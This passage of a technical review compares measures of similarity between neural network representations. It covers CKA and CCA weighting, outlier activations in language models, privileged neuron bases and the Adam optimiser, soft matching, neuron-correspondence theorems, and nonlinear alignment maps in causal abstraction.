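| Fine-tuning seed | sentences built to defeat a shortcut | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonym test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
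| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | numerical test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

CKA did best when the representations differed mainly in layer, and worst when they differed mainly in which components had been deleted. The second result follows partly from the test's design, because deleting the smallest components first produces the kind of change to which CKA gives little weight.

The third row is harder to reconcile with the view that weak directions are noise. Its 100 models were all fine-tuned from one pretrained BERT and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. They were about equally accurate on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on difficult ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Although Ding and colleagues compared activations only on ordinary sentences, the two measures that give more weight to small components tracked the differences in accuracy on difficult sentences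 better than CKA did. So some of the variation between seeds that CKA discounts is associated with real differences in behaviour.

All of these numbers are limited by the probes, which measure what can be extracted from BERT's last layer, not what BERT uses. The averages over the language tests (0.580 for Procrustes, 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA) are also too close to support one weighting for every purpose.

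### When a few inputs supply the variance

Strong directions can be as misleading as weak ones. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied a copy of a representation in which some inputs stay where they are and all the others move the same distance in the same direction. As this distance grows without limit, they prove, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

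$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{R}.$$

Here ρ is the fraction of inputs that stay, m is their mean activation vector after centring, $\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the average squared length of all the vectors, and R is the participation ratio of the variances along the principal components.

After centring, moving every input but one is the same as moving that one input the opposite way, so the formula covers the single outlier described earlier. With 10,000 inputs, R = 25, and an outlier whose original vector had typical length, the limit is 0.0005, even though the copy agrees with the original on 9,999 inputs.

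CKA approaches its limit only when the outlier is very distant, but it falls well before then. If the outlier moves in a direction that no other input uses, CKA is 0.71 at 45 times the typical vector length and 0.20 at 100 times.

The displacement has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weight vectors are perpendicular to it. Davari and colleagues also show that shifting a whole class of inputs away from the others can leave the separating hyperplane and its margin unchanged. If each class has half of the inputs, the difference between the classes makes up 10% of the variance, and R = 25, this shift lowers CKA to 0.5, even though a classifier would treat the two versions alike.

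The low score is still correct for a claim about distances. Outliers also occur naturally. Davari and colleagues cite a finding by Nguyen and colleagues that, in very large image networks, a few dominant images with similar characteristics made many consecutive layers look alike under CKA.

### Very large activations in language models

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values far larger than the others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B were only 30 to 40 and occurred in the final layers. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, whereas models without them needed hundreds of components.

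On the first kind of layer, CKA mostly compares one direction. If one direction has half of the variance and a hundred others share the rest equally, it gets 99% of CKA's weight, as in the earlier example. A high CKA score between two such layers may show only that both have the same outlier direction.

A single very large coordinate can also dominate a cosine. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) estimated a direction for negation in each of four languages and compared them by cosine. In Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, one very large coordinate substantially inflated the similarity between languages. If two vectors have the value 30 in one coordinate and unrelated remainders of length 10, their cosine is 0.9. The study therefore set the coordinate to zero before every comparison of Gemma models, and tested separately whether it also distorted the experiments that add or remove the directions.

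*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compared a model's hidden states on clean and altered text, and removed the five coordinates with the highest variance before computing CKA. This changes the invariance group as well as the weighting, because a rotation changes the variance of individual coordinates. Removing the top five principal components instead would preserve the invariance group.

Deleting the outliers may be a mistake. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether they are only a side effect of the residual stream's many uses. In a controlled test, it gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate protected channel for their answers. The same kind of outlier formed in the new channel, in a fixed coordinate at the start token, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made it larger. The study takes this as evidence that the outliers have a function.

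Outlier coordinates may serve different functions in different models. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examined coordinates that take extreme values on a wide range of inputs, not only on particular tokens. In many models, these coordinates raise the probability of frequent words regardless of context. Removing them affected the accuracy of stable-12b but not of opt-13b or gemma-9b. Deleting outliers before comparing two models may therefore remove noise from one but part of the mechanism of the other.

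CKA subtracts each coordinate's mean, which leaves little of a coordinate that is huge but nearly constant. But a coordinate that is huge only on the start token still has high variance after centring, unless the researcher leaves that token out.

### Removing the directions and measuring the loss

For a given network, one can ask directly how much a direction matters. Replace the activations along it with their mean, run the remaining layers as they are, and measure how much the loss rises. If the next layer is linear and gives direction i the weights $W_i$, removing the direction changes its outputs by a mean squared amount of

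$$v_i \lVert W_i \rVert^2.$$

This differs from both CKA, which weights direction $i$ by $v_i^2$, and CCA, which weights every direction by 1. If two directions have variances of 100 and 1 and outgoing weights of 0.1 and 1, both get a value of 1. If the outgoing weights are 0.1 and 0, only the high-variance direction matters. The two cases can't be told apart from activations alone, as in the earlier example of two networks with identical activations.

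The evidence so far is mixed. Raghu and colleagues' network kept nearly all its accuracy with only 25 of a layer's 512 directions, so discounting most of that layer was safe. Lampinen and colleagues' network lost the hard feature entirely when only two components remained. Ding and colleagues measured a probe's loss after deleting directions from BERT's representations. Running BERT's own output layer after the same deletions would better test what BERT uses.

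The result depends heavily on which inputs are used. If removing a direction raises the loss by 2 nats on one input in a thousand and has no effect on the others, the average loss rises by only 0.002 nats. Lampinen and colleagues describe a related finding by Friedman and colleagues, who kept only the top principal components of a transformer's keys and queries. The simplified model remained accurate on familiar data but failed on harder test sets. Reporting the loss separately for rare and difficult inputs would reveal such cases.

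Removing directions one at a time can also mislead. If two directions carry the same information, deleting either one alone changes nothing, but deleting both may ruin the output. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) add that a strong intervention on one feature can mask another's contribution, and that researchers usually intervene on directions they have already found with variance-based tools such as principal component analysis. Deleting all the low-variance directions at once avoids that last problem, because it doesn't require knowing in advance which features they carry.

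The test, which deletes the smallest principal components and measures the loss, also assumes part of the invariance group, because removing a direction means leaving everything at right angles to it unchanged. If an invertible map stretches the space and the next layer is adjusted to compensate, the network computes the same function. But deleting the smallest principal components then removes different information and can give a different loss.

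## Permutations and privileged neurons

CCA, linear CKA and Procrustes distance weight directions differently, but all three are invariant to rotations, so none of them depends on what any single neuron responds to. If single neurons matter, these measures discard relevant information, and the right invariance group may be as small as the permutations.

A layer has a privileged basis when its neuron axes, or some other set of axes, differ from randomly rotated ones in a way that matters. Researchers use the term for three claims:

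- Architecture: the network's operations act on each neuron separately, so they treat the neuron axes differently from other directions.
- Alignment: training places features, such as the presence of a wheel in an image, along single neurons instead of spreading them over many.
- Convergence: networks trained from different random starting weights end up with the same neurons in a different order.

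An architecture can privilege individual neurons even if training doesn't align features with them, and two networks can each align features with neurons but learn different features. Only convergence, where both networks align the same features with individual neurons, implies that a rotation-invariant measure misses something they have in common.

### Rotating before a ReLU

Suppose two neurons receive the weighted sums t and −t, where t varies between inputs. After a ReLU, their activations add up to |t|, so the next layer can compute |t| with weights of 1 and 1. If we rotate the two sums by 45 degrees before the ReLU, neuron 1 receives 1.41t and neuron 2 receives 0. Every negative t now gives the activations (0, 0), so no later layer can recover |t|.

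Suppose two neurons have activations (t, −t), which a 45° rotation turns into (√2t, 0). Every rotation-invariant measure treats these two versions as identical before a ReLU. After the ReLU, a linear readout can still recover t from the original version but not from the rotated one. For inputs with t equal to −2, −1, 1 and 2, linear CKA between the two versions after the ReLU is still 0.91, although the rotated version no longer distinguishes the first two inputs.

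Godfrey and colleagues study the ReLU's symmetry group, the permutations with positive scaling. They prove that if this group preserves a finite set of rays, where a ray is all positive multiples of one vector, the set contains only rays along the neuron axes, in either the positive or the negative direction. Permuting and rescaling neurons turns the ray along one neuron's axis into the ray along another's, but it can turn the ray through (1, 1) into infinitely many others, such as those through (1, 10) and (1, 100).

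This establishes the architecture claim for ReLU layers, but training might still make little use of the axes. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this on a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the first layer's weighted sums by a random orthogonal matrix, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same to each later layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations. The error rose about as much as when they froze the layers at random weights, and it rose more for later layers.

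A rotation built in before training would do no harm, because the preceding weights could learn to cancel it. The damage from adding one after training shows that the trained weights had adapted to the ReLU's axes.

### Are single neurons easier to interpret?

If training aligns features with neurons, single neurons should match recognisable concepts more often than random mixtures of neurons do. Bau and colleagues tested this with their network dissection method, which counts how many units in a layer match a concept from a fixed list. The count fell as they rotated a layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, away from its neuron axes.

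Godfrey and colleagues asked whether the activation function causes this. They compared three ImageNet classifiers: an ordinary ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 retrained without the ReLU at the end of each residual block, and a ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function there. To rotate gradually, they applied fractional powers $Q^\alpha$ of a random rotation Q, which run from no rotation at α = 0 to the full rotation at α = 1.

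As α grew, the number of interpretable units fell in the ordinary ResNet-50, stayed constant in the modified ResNet-50, and rose in the ConvNeXt. The two ResNets are the cleaner comparison, since the ConvNeXt differs in other ways too. Both networks without the final activation function had far fewer interpretable units in every basis, so removing the ReLU did more than remove the neurons' advantage.

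The test depends on a list of concepts that people chose, so a neuron that responds consistently to something outside the list counts as uninterpretable. The test also examines one network at a time, so it can provide evidence about alignment but not about convergence.

### The residual stream and Adam

The residual stream should have no privileged basis, because every layer reads from it and writes to it through a linear map. Yet the very large activations described in the previous section occur in only a few coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these outliers line up with the axes in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*.

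Kurtosis can measure how closely features align with the coordinate axes. It is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. If each feature points in a random direction, the coordinates of an activation vector look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with 999 coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution and one coordinate of 30 has a kurtosis of about 225. A random rotation spreads that 30 over all the coordinates, with a magnitude of about 1 on each, and brings the kurtosis back to about 3. A kurtosis well above 3 is therefore a sign of a privileged basis. A kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, because features can have normally distributed activations.

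In a transformer of 200 million parameters with 1,280 coordinates, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates in a typical layer and a kurtosis far above 3. They then tested possible causes:

- LayerNorm depends slightly on the axes, but a model with a normalisation that doesn't had tails at least as heavy.
- Limited numerical precision might favour putting large and small features in separate coordinates. But when they rotated all the matrices of a trained model that read from or write to the stream, the loss barely changed.
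- They trained one model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers' computations, the same for every layer. It performed as well as the ordinary model. The outliers appeared in the coordinates where the layers computed, while the stream itself had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.
- In another model, each read and write had its own rotation. It also performed as well, and the outliers nearly vanished, which suggests that many layers have to share coordinates for large outliers to form.

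Transformers can therefore work without the privileged basis, and something in training creates it. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the Adam optimiser was the cause, but had not tested any others.

Two later studies did. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. They reported that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, the value for a normal distribution) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. They trained both models to the same loss, which took SGD about 16 times as many steps.

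Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained versions of GPT-2 and found a kurtosis of about 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, a related optimiser, and 3 with SGD. The SGD model also predicted text worst, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether its low kurtosis came from the optimiser or from its being a weaker model. To test this, they built OrthoAdam, which keeps Adam's running averages of the gradients in randomly rotated coordinates. It removed the outliers without lowering performance.

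This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers, and it affects the choice of group. A claim about what the network computes can still ignore rotations of an RMSNorm residual stream, but a claim about the geometry that Adam produces can ignore only permutations and sign flips, to which Adam is equivariant. Adam's bias also doesn't make two runs more likely to put the same feature in their outlier coordinates, so it is not evidence of convergence.

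### Soft matching and the rotation test

To test convergence, a measure has to pair up neurons and must not allow rotations. The one-to-one matching distance does this for layers of equal width. Khosla and Williams generalised it to layers of $N_x$ and $N_y$ neurons. Let $x_i$ and $y_j$ be the lists of responses of neuron i in one network and neuron j in the other. The soft matching distance is

$$d(X,Y) = \sqrt{\min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - y_j \rVert^2},$$

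where P is a table of non-negative shares. Each row of P adds up to $1/N_x$ and each column to $1/N_y$, so every neuron in a layer has the same total weight, which P may divide among several partners. With equal widths, the best P is an ordinary one-to-one pairing. The formula is a known distance between distributions, the Wasserstein distance, so it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. If we centre the response lists and scale them to length 1, the same P gives the soft matching score, the average correlation between matched neurons.

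A simpler approach would pair each neuron with its most similar partner, but a wide layer could then match layers that are unrelated to each other. Khosla and Williams give the example of two three-neuron layers whose responses are uncorrelated, and a third layer that contains copies of all six neurons. Under the simpler approach, each small layer matches the large one perfectly, even though the two small layers have a similarity of 0. Soft matching gives each small layer a score of 0.5 with the large one.

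To test for convergence, they gradually rotate one network's activations, using the same fractional powers $Q^\alpha$, and recompute the score at each step. The score should fall if the two networks' neurons correspond, and should stay the same on average if their axes are unrelated. The score between the running example and a rotated copy of itself falls from 1 with no rotation to 0.94 at 22.5 degrees and 0.81 at 45 degrees.

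The score fell steadily for two ResNet20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. It also fell between different architectures, ResNet20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on different datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The pattern held in early and late convolutional layers. Khosla and Williams conclude that the networks arrive at similar, though not identical, axes.

The score can fall after rotation even if no neuron has a particular counterpart in the other network, so a fall is limited evidence that individual neurons match. Suppose every neuron in both networks responds more strongly to high-contrast images and is otherwise unrelated to any neuron in the other network. Every pair then has a positive correlation, so any pairing gives a positive score. Rotation makes about half of the mixed neurons respond negatively to contrast, which lowers the score. Comparing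 the best pairing with a random one in the original axes would distinguish this case from one in which neurons do have particular counterparts.

### Axes in brains

Khosla and Williams also compared four image classifiers, two convolutional and two transformer-based, with brain scans of four people who had each viewed the same 1,000 images three times. They looked at three pathways of the visual system. Linear regression from network activations to brain responses gave similar scores to every combination of network and pathway. Soft matching, however, scored the convolutional networks higher than the transformer-based ones on the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, and scored all four networks higher on that pathway than on the other two.

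These results agree with what neuroscientists expected, but that alone doesn't show that the measure is better. Each unit in a brain scan also averages over many neurons. The last layers of a vision transformer pass their output through the residual stream, whose coordinates the architecture does not privilege, so the transformers' low scores may reflect where Khosla and Williams read the activations.

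*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) examines whether tuning in brains and networks is arbitrary. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) cites a 2024 paper with the same title as Khosla et al.'s as evidence that single units, filters and brain-scan voxels can have systematically aligned tuning.

*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* proposes that certain axes help performance because nonlinear activation functions break rotational symmetry. Another possible explanation is that brains devote units to faces, places and food because these matter to people, but the paper points out that artificial networks, where that reason doesn't apply, also contain units selective for particular classes. Symmetry breaking would explain why axes matter, though two networks could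 still solve a task equally well with different ones.

### Weaker likeness neuron by neuron

Brown and colleagues found that networks often use different axes. They trained pairs of ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, at widths up to 32 times the standard one. For each pair, they found the one-to-one pairing of neurons with the largest total covariance and averaged the result over layers. This average stayed nearly constant as width increased, and far from a perfect match. It should have risen if wide networks converged on the same neurons.

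Earlier studies had suggested otherwise. They permuted one network's neurons to match another's, averaged the two networks' weights, and found that the averaged network lost less accuracy as width grew. Brown and colleagues found the same improvement without any permutation. Averaging a trained network with a random one also did less damage at larger widths. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise in their weights better, which makes averaging a poor test of whether their neurons correspond.

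Two networks with random weights matched each other better, neuron by neuron, than two trained networks did, at every width except the narrowest. This result is harder to reconcile with convergence. Random neurons respond mostly to simple properties of the images, and there are many of them, so a similar partner is easy to find, whereas training makes neurons more selective.

This is consistent with Khosla and Williams because the two studies use different baselines. The trained networks' axes match each other better than randomly rotated axes do, but worse than the axes of untrained networks do. Both comparisons use small image classifiers, and neither shows that most neurons have a close counterpart.

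Godfrey and colleagues also found a gap between the groups when they scored 32 pairs of convolutional networks. Their measure that allows only permutations with scaling gave 0.62 at the third layer and 0.44 at the tenth, while Procrustes similarity gave 0.77 and 0.51. Some gap is expected, since rotations include permutations.

Neurons in two networks correspond much more closely when the networks share early layers. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second from new random weights. Freezing two blocks was enough to significantly raise the correlation between the networks' later neurons, in ConvNeXt models on CIFAR-10 and in vision transformers on ImageNet. Both architectures have residual connections, which carry the frozen blocks' coordinates forward to later layers. Researchers can therefore use shared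 layers to make two networks' neurons comparable, but the resulting similarity is not independent convergence.

### When linear likeness forces neuron-level likeness

Yamins and Nayebi prove that linear matches at two successive layers constrain the tuning of single neurons, even though the stretches and rotations that CCA ignores seem to leave that tuning completely open.

Take two ReLU networks, A and B. Let z be A's weighted sums in one layer, before the ReLU, and W and b the weights and biases of the next layer. Suppose an affine map z ↦ Tz + a turns A's sums into B's in this layer, and another affine map, with matrix T′ and shift a′, does so in the next. Neither map may send two different vectors to the same place. Since both networks also compute the next layer from this one,

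$$W_B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Tz + a) + b_B = T'\big(W_A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + b_A\big) + a'.$$

The right side bends only where one of A's neurons switches on or off, at $z_j = 0$, and the left side bends only where one of B's neurons switches. Since the two sides are equal, they must bend in the same places.

For this to say something about every neuron, the task has to use every neuron. A neuron counts as used if the inputs include points on both sides of its switching boundary, if its outgoing weights are not all zero, and if no other neuron switches along the same part of that boundary. Crossing a used neuron's boundary changes the slope of the next layer's sums. The matrix T′ cannot hide the change, because it maps no non-zero vector to zero. So each of A's boundaries must coincide with one of B's. Two affine functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, which gives

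$$(Tz + a)_i = \alpha_j z_j$$

for some neuron i of B and some non-zero number $\alpha_j$. Every used neuron in A therefore has its own counterpart in B, up to scale.

A two-neuron example shows why a rotation fails. Let B's weighted sums be A's rotated by 45 degrees, so that B's first neuron receives $(z_1 - z_2)/1.41$. Consider inputs with z = (2 + s, 2 − s), where s runs from −1 to 1. Both of A's neurons stay active, so the weighted sums in A's next layer change at a constant rate. B's first neuron stays at 0 until s reaches 0, then rises. An affine map cannot turn a straight line into a bent one, so if B's next layer uses that neuron, no affine map can reproduce that layer from A's.

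Yamins and Nayebi also prove a lower bound on the share of matched neurons. Let m be the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of the given architecture can reach a certain loss, and d the width of A's layer. If A reaches that loss, at least m/d of the neurons in its layer have a counterpart. For a layer of 512 neurons and a task that needs at least 300, the share is at least 300/512, or about 59%. They prove a similar result for softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU, using the curvature of softplus where the ReLU proof uses the kink.

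### Do trained networks meet the assumptions?

The theorem's relevance depends on how nearly trained networks satisfy its assumptions. An approximate version covers networks that match linearly with some error, and subtracts from m/d a term that grows with the square of the error, divided by a constant that depends on the set of networks considered. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated this constant for any architecture, so the bound does not yet show how small the error must be.

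Thobani and colleagues compared AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds and found that they were close to linearly aligned before each nonlinearity but much less so just after it. Yamins and Nayebi read this drop as a sign that the networks use their neurons. They argue that a perfect linear match after the nonlinearity would make the nonlinearity irrelevant. But two copies of one network use the same neurons and match perfectly after the ReLU, so a perfect match does not show that the nonlinearity is irrelevant.

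The drop is better evidence against neuron-level matching. If every neuron had a counterpart with a positive multiplier, the linear match would survive the ReLU, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). The theorem also allows negative multipliers, but only if the linear contributions of the flipped neurons cancel exactly. So although the pre-ReLU match was close, it was apparently not close enough for the theorem's conclusion to hold for most neurons.

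Excess width weakens the guarantee. If a network of standard width reaches the required loss, a network 32 times wider can imitate it by giving all the extra neurons zero outgoing weights, so m is at most the standard width and the guaranteed share m/d is at most 1/32, or about 3%. Yamins and Nayebi reply that common layers are not very wide for their tasks, and that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the added neurons are useful. They propose measuring m/d by pruning neurons or retraining narrower networks. A trained wide network may also use far more neurons than the minimum, in which case the exact theorem covers all the neurons it uses.

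But width also makes close linear agreement possible without matching neurons. Suppose a layer reads 100 inputs and has 10,000 ReLU neurons with random weight vectors of length 1, and the next layer adds up their outputs. The sum is nearly proportional to the length of the input vector, with a typical error of about 1.5%. A second network with different random weights computes the length almost as accurately. The two networks' weighted sums before the ReLU are exact linear functions of each other, and their next layers differ by only about 2%, because many small kinks in different places can add up to nearly the same function. Yet a typical neuron in one network has a cosine of only about 0.4 with the most similar neuron in the other.

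Features spread over many neurons affect the theorem in the same way. They do not violate its assumptions, because the theorem concerns the boundaries of neurons, whatever those neurons represent. They matter because two networks can spread the same features over different sets of neurons and still nearly agree in the next layer. Godfrey and colleagues mention distributed features as a possible reason why permutations with scaling stitch networks together less well than unrestricted linear maps.

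The theorem also requires a continuous range of inputs that crosses each boundary, but researchers test linear alignment on a finite set of inputs. When there are more neurons than inputs, an exact linear match is automatic and puts no constraint on the neurons.

A second theorem, for minimal networks (those without redundant neurons), does not assume that successive layers match. If two such networks match linearly at their final compared layer, their neurons also match in the earlier layers, except for a set of weights that has probability zero under a random draw. But training does not draw weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it tends to produce these exceptional weights.

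In transformers, they find that neurons inside the feed-forward layers are privileged while the coordinates of the residual stream are not. They use this to explain why Kapoor and colleagues found little sign of privileged axes in vision transformers. Those comparisons used the residual stream, where the theorem doesn't predict privileged axes.

Linear CKA can be well below 1 even when every neuron in each network has an exact match in the other. Suppose one network has the two neurons of the running example, and another has neuron 1 and a hundred copies of neuron 2. The hundred copies affect the table of scalar products just as multiplying neuron 2 by ten does, so linear CKA is 0.49. The soft matching score is 0.75, because it gives every copy its own weight, and the CCA score is 1. Because duplicates affect CKA in this way, Yamins and Nayebi propose removing them before computing it.

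They also suggest that the search for the right measure is "a bit moot", since networks trained on a hard enough task will match under a strict measure if they match under a loose one. But the choice of measure still matters for the networks that researchers actually compare. They cite Soni and colleagues, who scored many models against brain data and found correlations of only 0.64 to 0.73 between the results of ridge regression, linear CKA and representational similarity analysis.

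## Nonlinear and topological sameness and the risk of an empty claim

Neuron-level measures allow very few transformations. The opposite choice is to let a map bend activation space.

Suppose two networks each have a layer with a single neuron that responds to the number of dots in an image. For images with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 dots, the first network's neuron has activations of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the second's has their base-10 logarithms, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each activation determines the other, but no linear map relates them, and CCA and linear CKA both give 0.68.

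Trained networks encode some things in curved form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lists several examples, including two in which Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged on a circle in language models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged on a helix. A linear measure can match two circles of evenly spaced points by rotating one onto the other, but it can miss the similarity when two networks curve or space the same information differently.

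### A map between any two finite sets of activations

One response is to ignore every continuous invertible map. On a finite set of inputs, this leaves almost nothing to claim.

Take four images, two of dogs and two of ships. In the first network, a layer of two neurons gives (0,0) and (1,0) for the dogs and (5,0) and (6,0) for the ships. In the second, the dogs are at (0,1) and (5,3) and the ships at (1,2) and (6,4), so each dog is now closest to a ship. No linear or affine map turns the first set into the second, because the first four points lie on a line and the second four don't. Two continuous steps are enough, however:

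1. Add to neuron 2 an amount that depends only on neuron 1, namely 1, 3, 2 and 4 where neuron 1 is 0, 1, 5 and 6. The points become (0,1), (1,3), (5,2) and (6,4).
2. Add to neuron 1 an amount that depends only on neuron 2, namely 0, −4, 4 and 0 where neuron 2 is 1, 2, 3 and 4. The points become (0,1), (5,3), (1,2) and (6,4), as in the second network.

Between the listed values, the amounts can follow any continuous curve. Subtracting the same amount undoes each step, so the whole map is invertible.

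The construction works for any number of inputs and any layer of two or more neurons, as long as each network gives different inputs different activations. We first rotate both representations so that no two inputs have the same value on neuron 1 in the first representation or on neuron 2 in the second. Step 1 then moves every neuron except neuron 1 to its target, and step 2 moves neuron 1.

"The same up to a continuous invertible map" therefore means only that both networks keep the inputs distinct, which an untrained network can also do. Sameness up to a linear map becomes this uninformative only when there are about as many neurons as inputs, but with continuous invertible maps, two neurons are enough for 10,000 images. One neuron is not enough, because a continuous invertible map of a line always increases or always decreases, so it preserves or reverses the order of the activations.

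The claim would have content for a continuous range of inputs. For example, no continuous invertible map turns a full circle into a line segment. But researchers record responses to finitely many inputs, and the two steps can map 40 points on a circle to 40 points on a line.

Mutual information has the same weakness. If n inputs are equally likely and each gets its own activation vector, the vector identifies the input, so the mutual information between any two such layers is $\log_2 n$ bits, or 13.3 bits for 10,000 images, whatever the networks have learned. Practical estimates differ because researchers often sort activations into bins or add noise, which makes the scale of the activations matter again. In the dot example, the mutual information is 2 bits. Rounding the first network's activations to the nearest hundred gives 0, 0, 100 and 1,000, and the estimate drops to 1.5 bits.

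### Held-out inputs and limits on the map

Testing a map on inputs that weren't used to fit it makes the claim of sameness somewhat less empty. Suppose a fifth image gives (3, 0) in the first network. If the amounts in the two steps change linearly between the listed values, the map predicts (3, 2.5) for the second network. The second network could put the image anywhere, so a map that only connects its training points will usually predict the wrong position.

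A smooth curve through the same values would give a different prediction, so a held-out score depends on the fitting procedure as well as the two representations.

Limiting the map's complexity is a more direct remedy. Matching 10,000 arbitrary points in a layer of two neurons generally takes 20,000 parameters, whereas a linear map has four. If a map with a few hundred parameters matches the points well, the representations must be related in some regular way.

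When a researcher limits which maps are allowed, a successful fit shows only that a map of a certain kind and size, fitted in a certain way to a certain number of inputs, predicts one network from the other. The researcher can base the limit on evidence by checking which maps succeed between systems already known to be alike, such as two animals of the same species.

Limited classes of maps are usually not groups. For example, if we allow any map that changes no distance by more than a factor of two, applying two such maps in a row can change a distance by a factor of four. Networks A and B can then count as the same, and so can B and C, even though A and C do not.

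However, some nonlinear classes are groups. One consists of all the maps that apply a separate continuous, increasing and invertible function to each neuron. This group makes the two dot neurons equivalent, but a claim of sameness under it still has content, because each neuron must rank the inputs in the same order in both networks. Two unrelated neurons rank ten inputs identically with probability about one in 3.6 million. But the maps in this group act on each neuron separately, so a rotation that mixes neurons counts as a difference.

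### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Their main example is a task with four objects, where the answer is "yes" if the statements "objects 1 and 2 are equal" and "objects 3 and 4 are equal" are both true or both false. One candidate algorithm computes the two equalities and then compares them.

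To test it, the researcher runs the network on one input and replaces part of its hidden activations with the values from another input. Suppose objects 1 and 2 are equal in the first input and objects 3 and 4 are not, so the answer is "no". The researcher then takes the part that supposedly stores whether objects 1 and 2 are equal and replaces it with its value from an input where they differ. Both equalities are now false, so the network should answer "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

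The information may be spread over many neurons, so the method passes the activations through an invertible alignment map, replaces some of the resulting coordinates, and maps the result back. Most work restricts this map to orthogonal matrices, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without the restriction.

They prove that any algorithm for the task then matches the network perfectly, under five assumptions:

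- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, some activation vector makes the network give that answer.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

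The proof builds the alignment map in two parts. The first maps the activation vectors so that no two share a value in any coordinate. This is possible because only countably many vectors occur, while there are uncountably many real numbers. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole vector, and therefore every variable the algorithm has computed so far.

Replacing a coordinate then usually creates a combination that no input produces. The inverse map can send each of these combinations to any unused activation vector, and it sends each one to a vector for which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give. By the third assumption, and because small changes to the activations don't change the answer when one clearly scores highest, there are uncountably many such vectors for every answer, so each combination can have its own.

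The alignment map in this proof only has to be invertible, so it can send nearby vectors far apart. Sutter and colleagues tested whether a continuous map fitted by gradient descent behaves better. They used reversible residual networks, whose layers add a learned function of one half of the coordinates to the other half, alternating between the halves. These layers have the same form as the two steps in the dogs and ships example.

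In a small fully connected network trained on the equality task, orthogonal maps matched the two-equality algorithm well in early layers and much worse in the third. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so where the variables appeared to be depended on the class of map. The most complex map also exceeded 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

They then tested Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. The candidate algorithm tracks the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps aligned it perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, and could also align it with the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. An alignment map leaves the network's ordinary behaviour unchanged, since mapping an unaltered vector there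 and back returns the same vector. The untrained network therefore still fails the task, and the map supplies the right answers only after a replacement.

The maps did not fit a third algorithm for the equality task, which stores a copy of the first object. Accuracy on a yes-or-no question stayed at about 50% under every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps, because further tests suggested that the activations do encode the first object. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that a given class contains it or that training will find it.

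The best reply to the theorem is to require that the alignment map generalise. They raise this themselves and describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. When they trained the alignment map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. But the learned maps did generalise to test sentences with familiar names, even for random networks. So held-out inputs help only if they differ from the training inputs in a way that matters to the claim.

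The other reply is to limit the complexity of the alignment map. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every step, including before training. Maps of one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only at the end. The complexity needed for a map to succeed therefore does distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

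Sutter and colleagues lean towards seeing this as support for linear encoding but say they cannot justify that formally. Even linear maps may partly learn the task, since they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. The earlier debate about probes raised the same issue. Some researchers proposed controls for how much a probe can memorise and others measured the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, but the field never settled on one rule.

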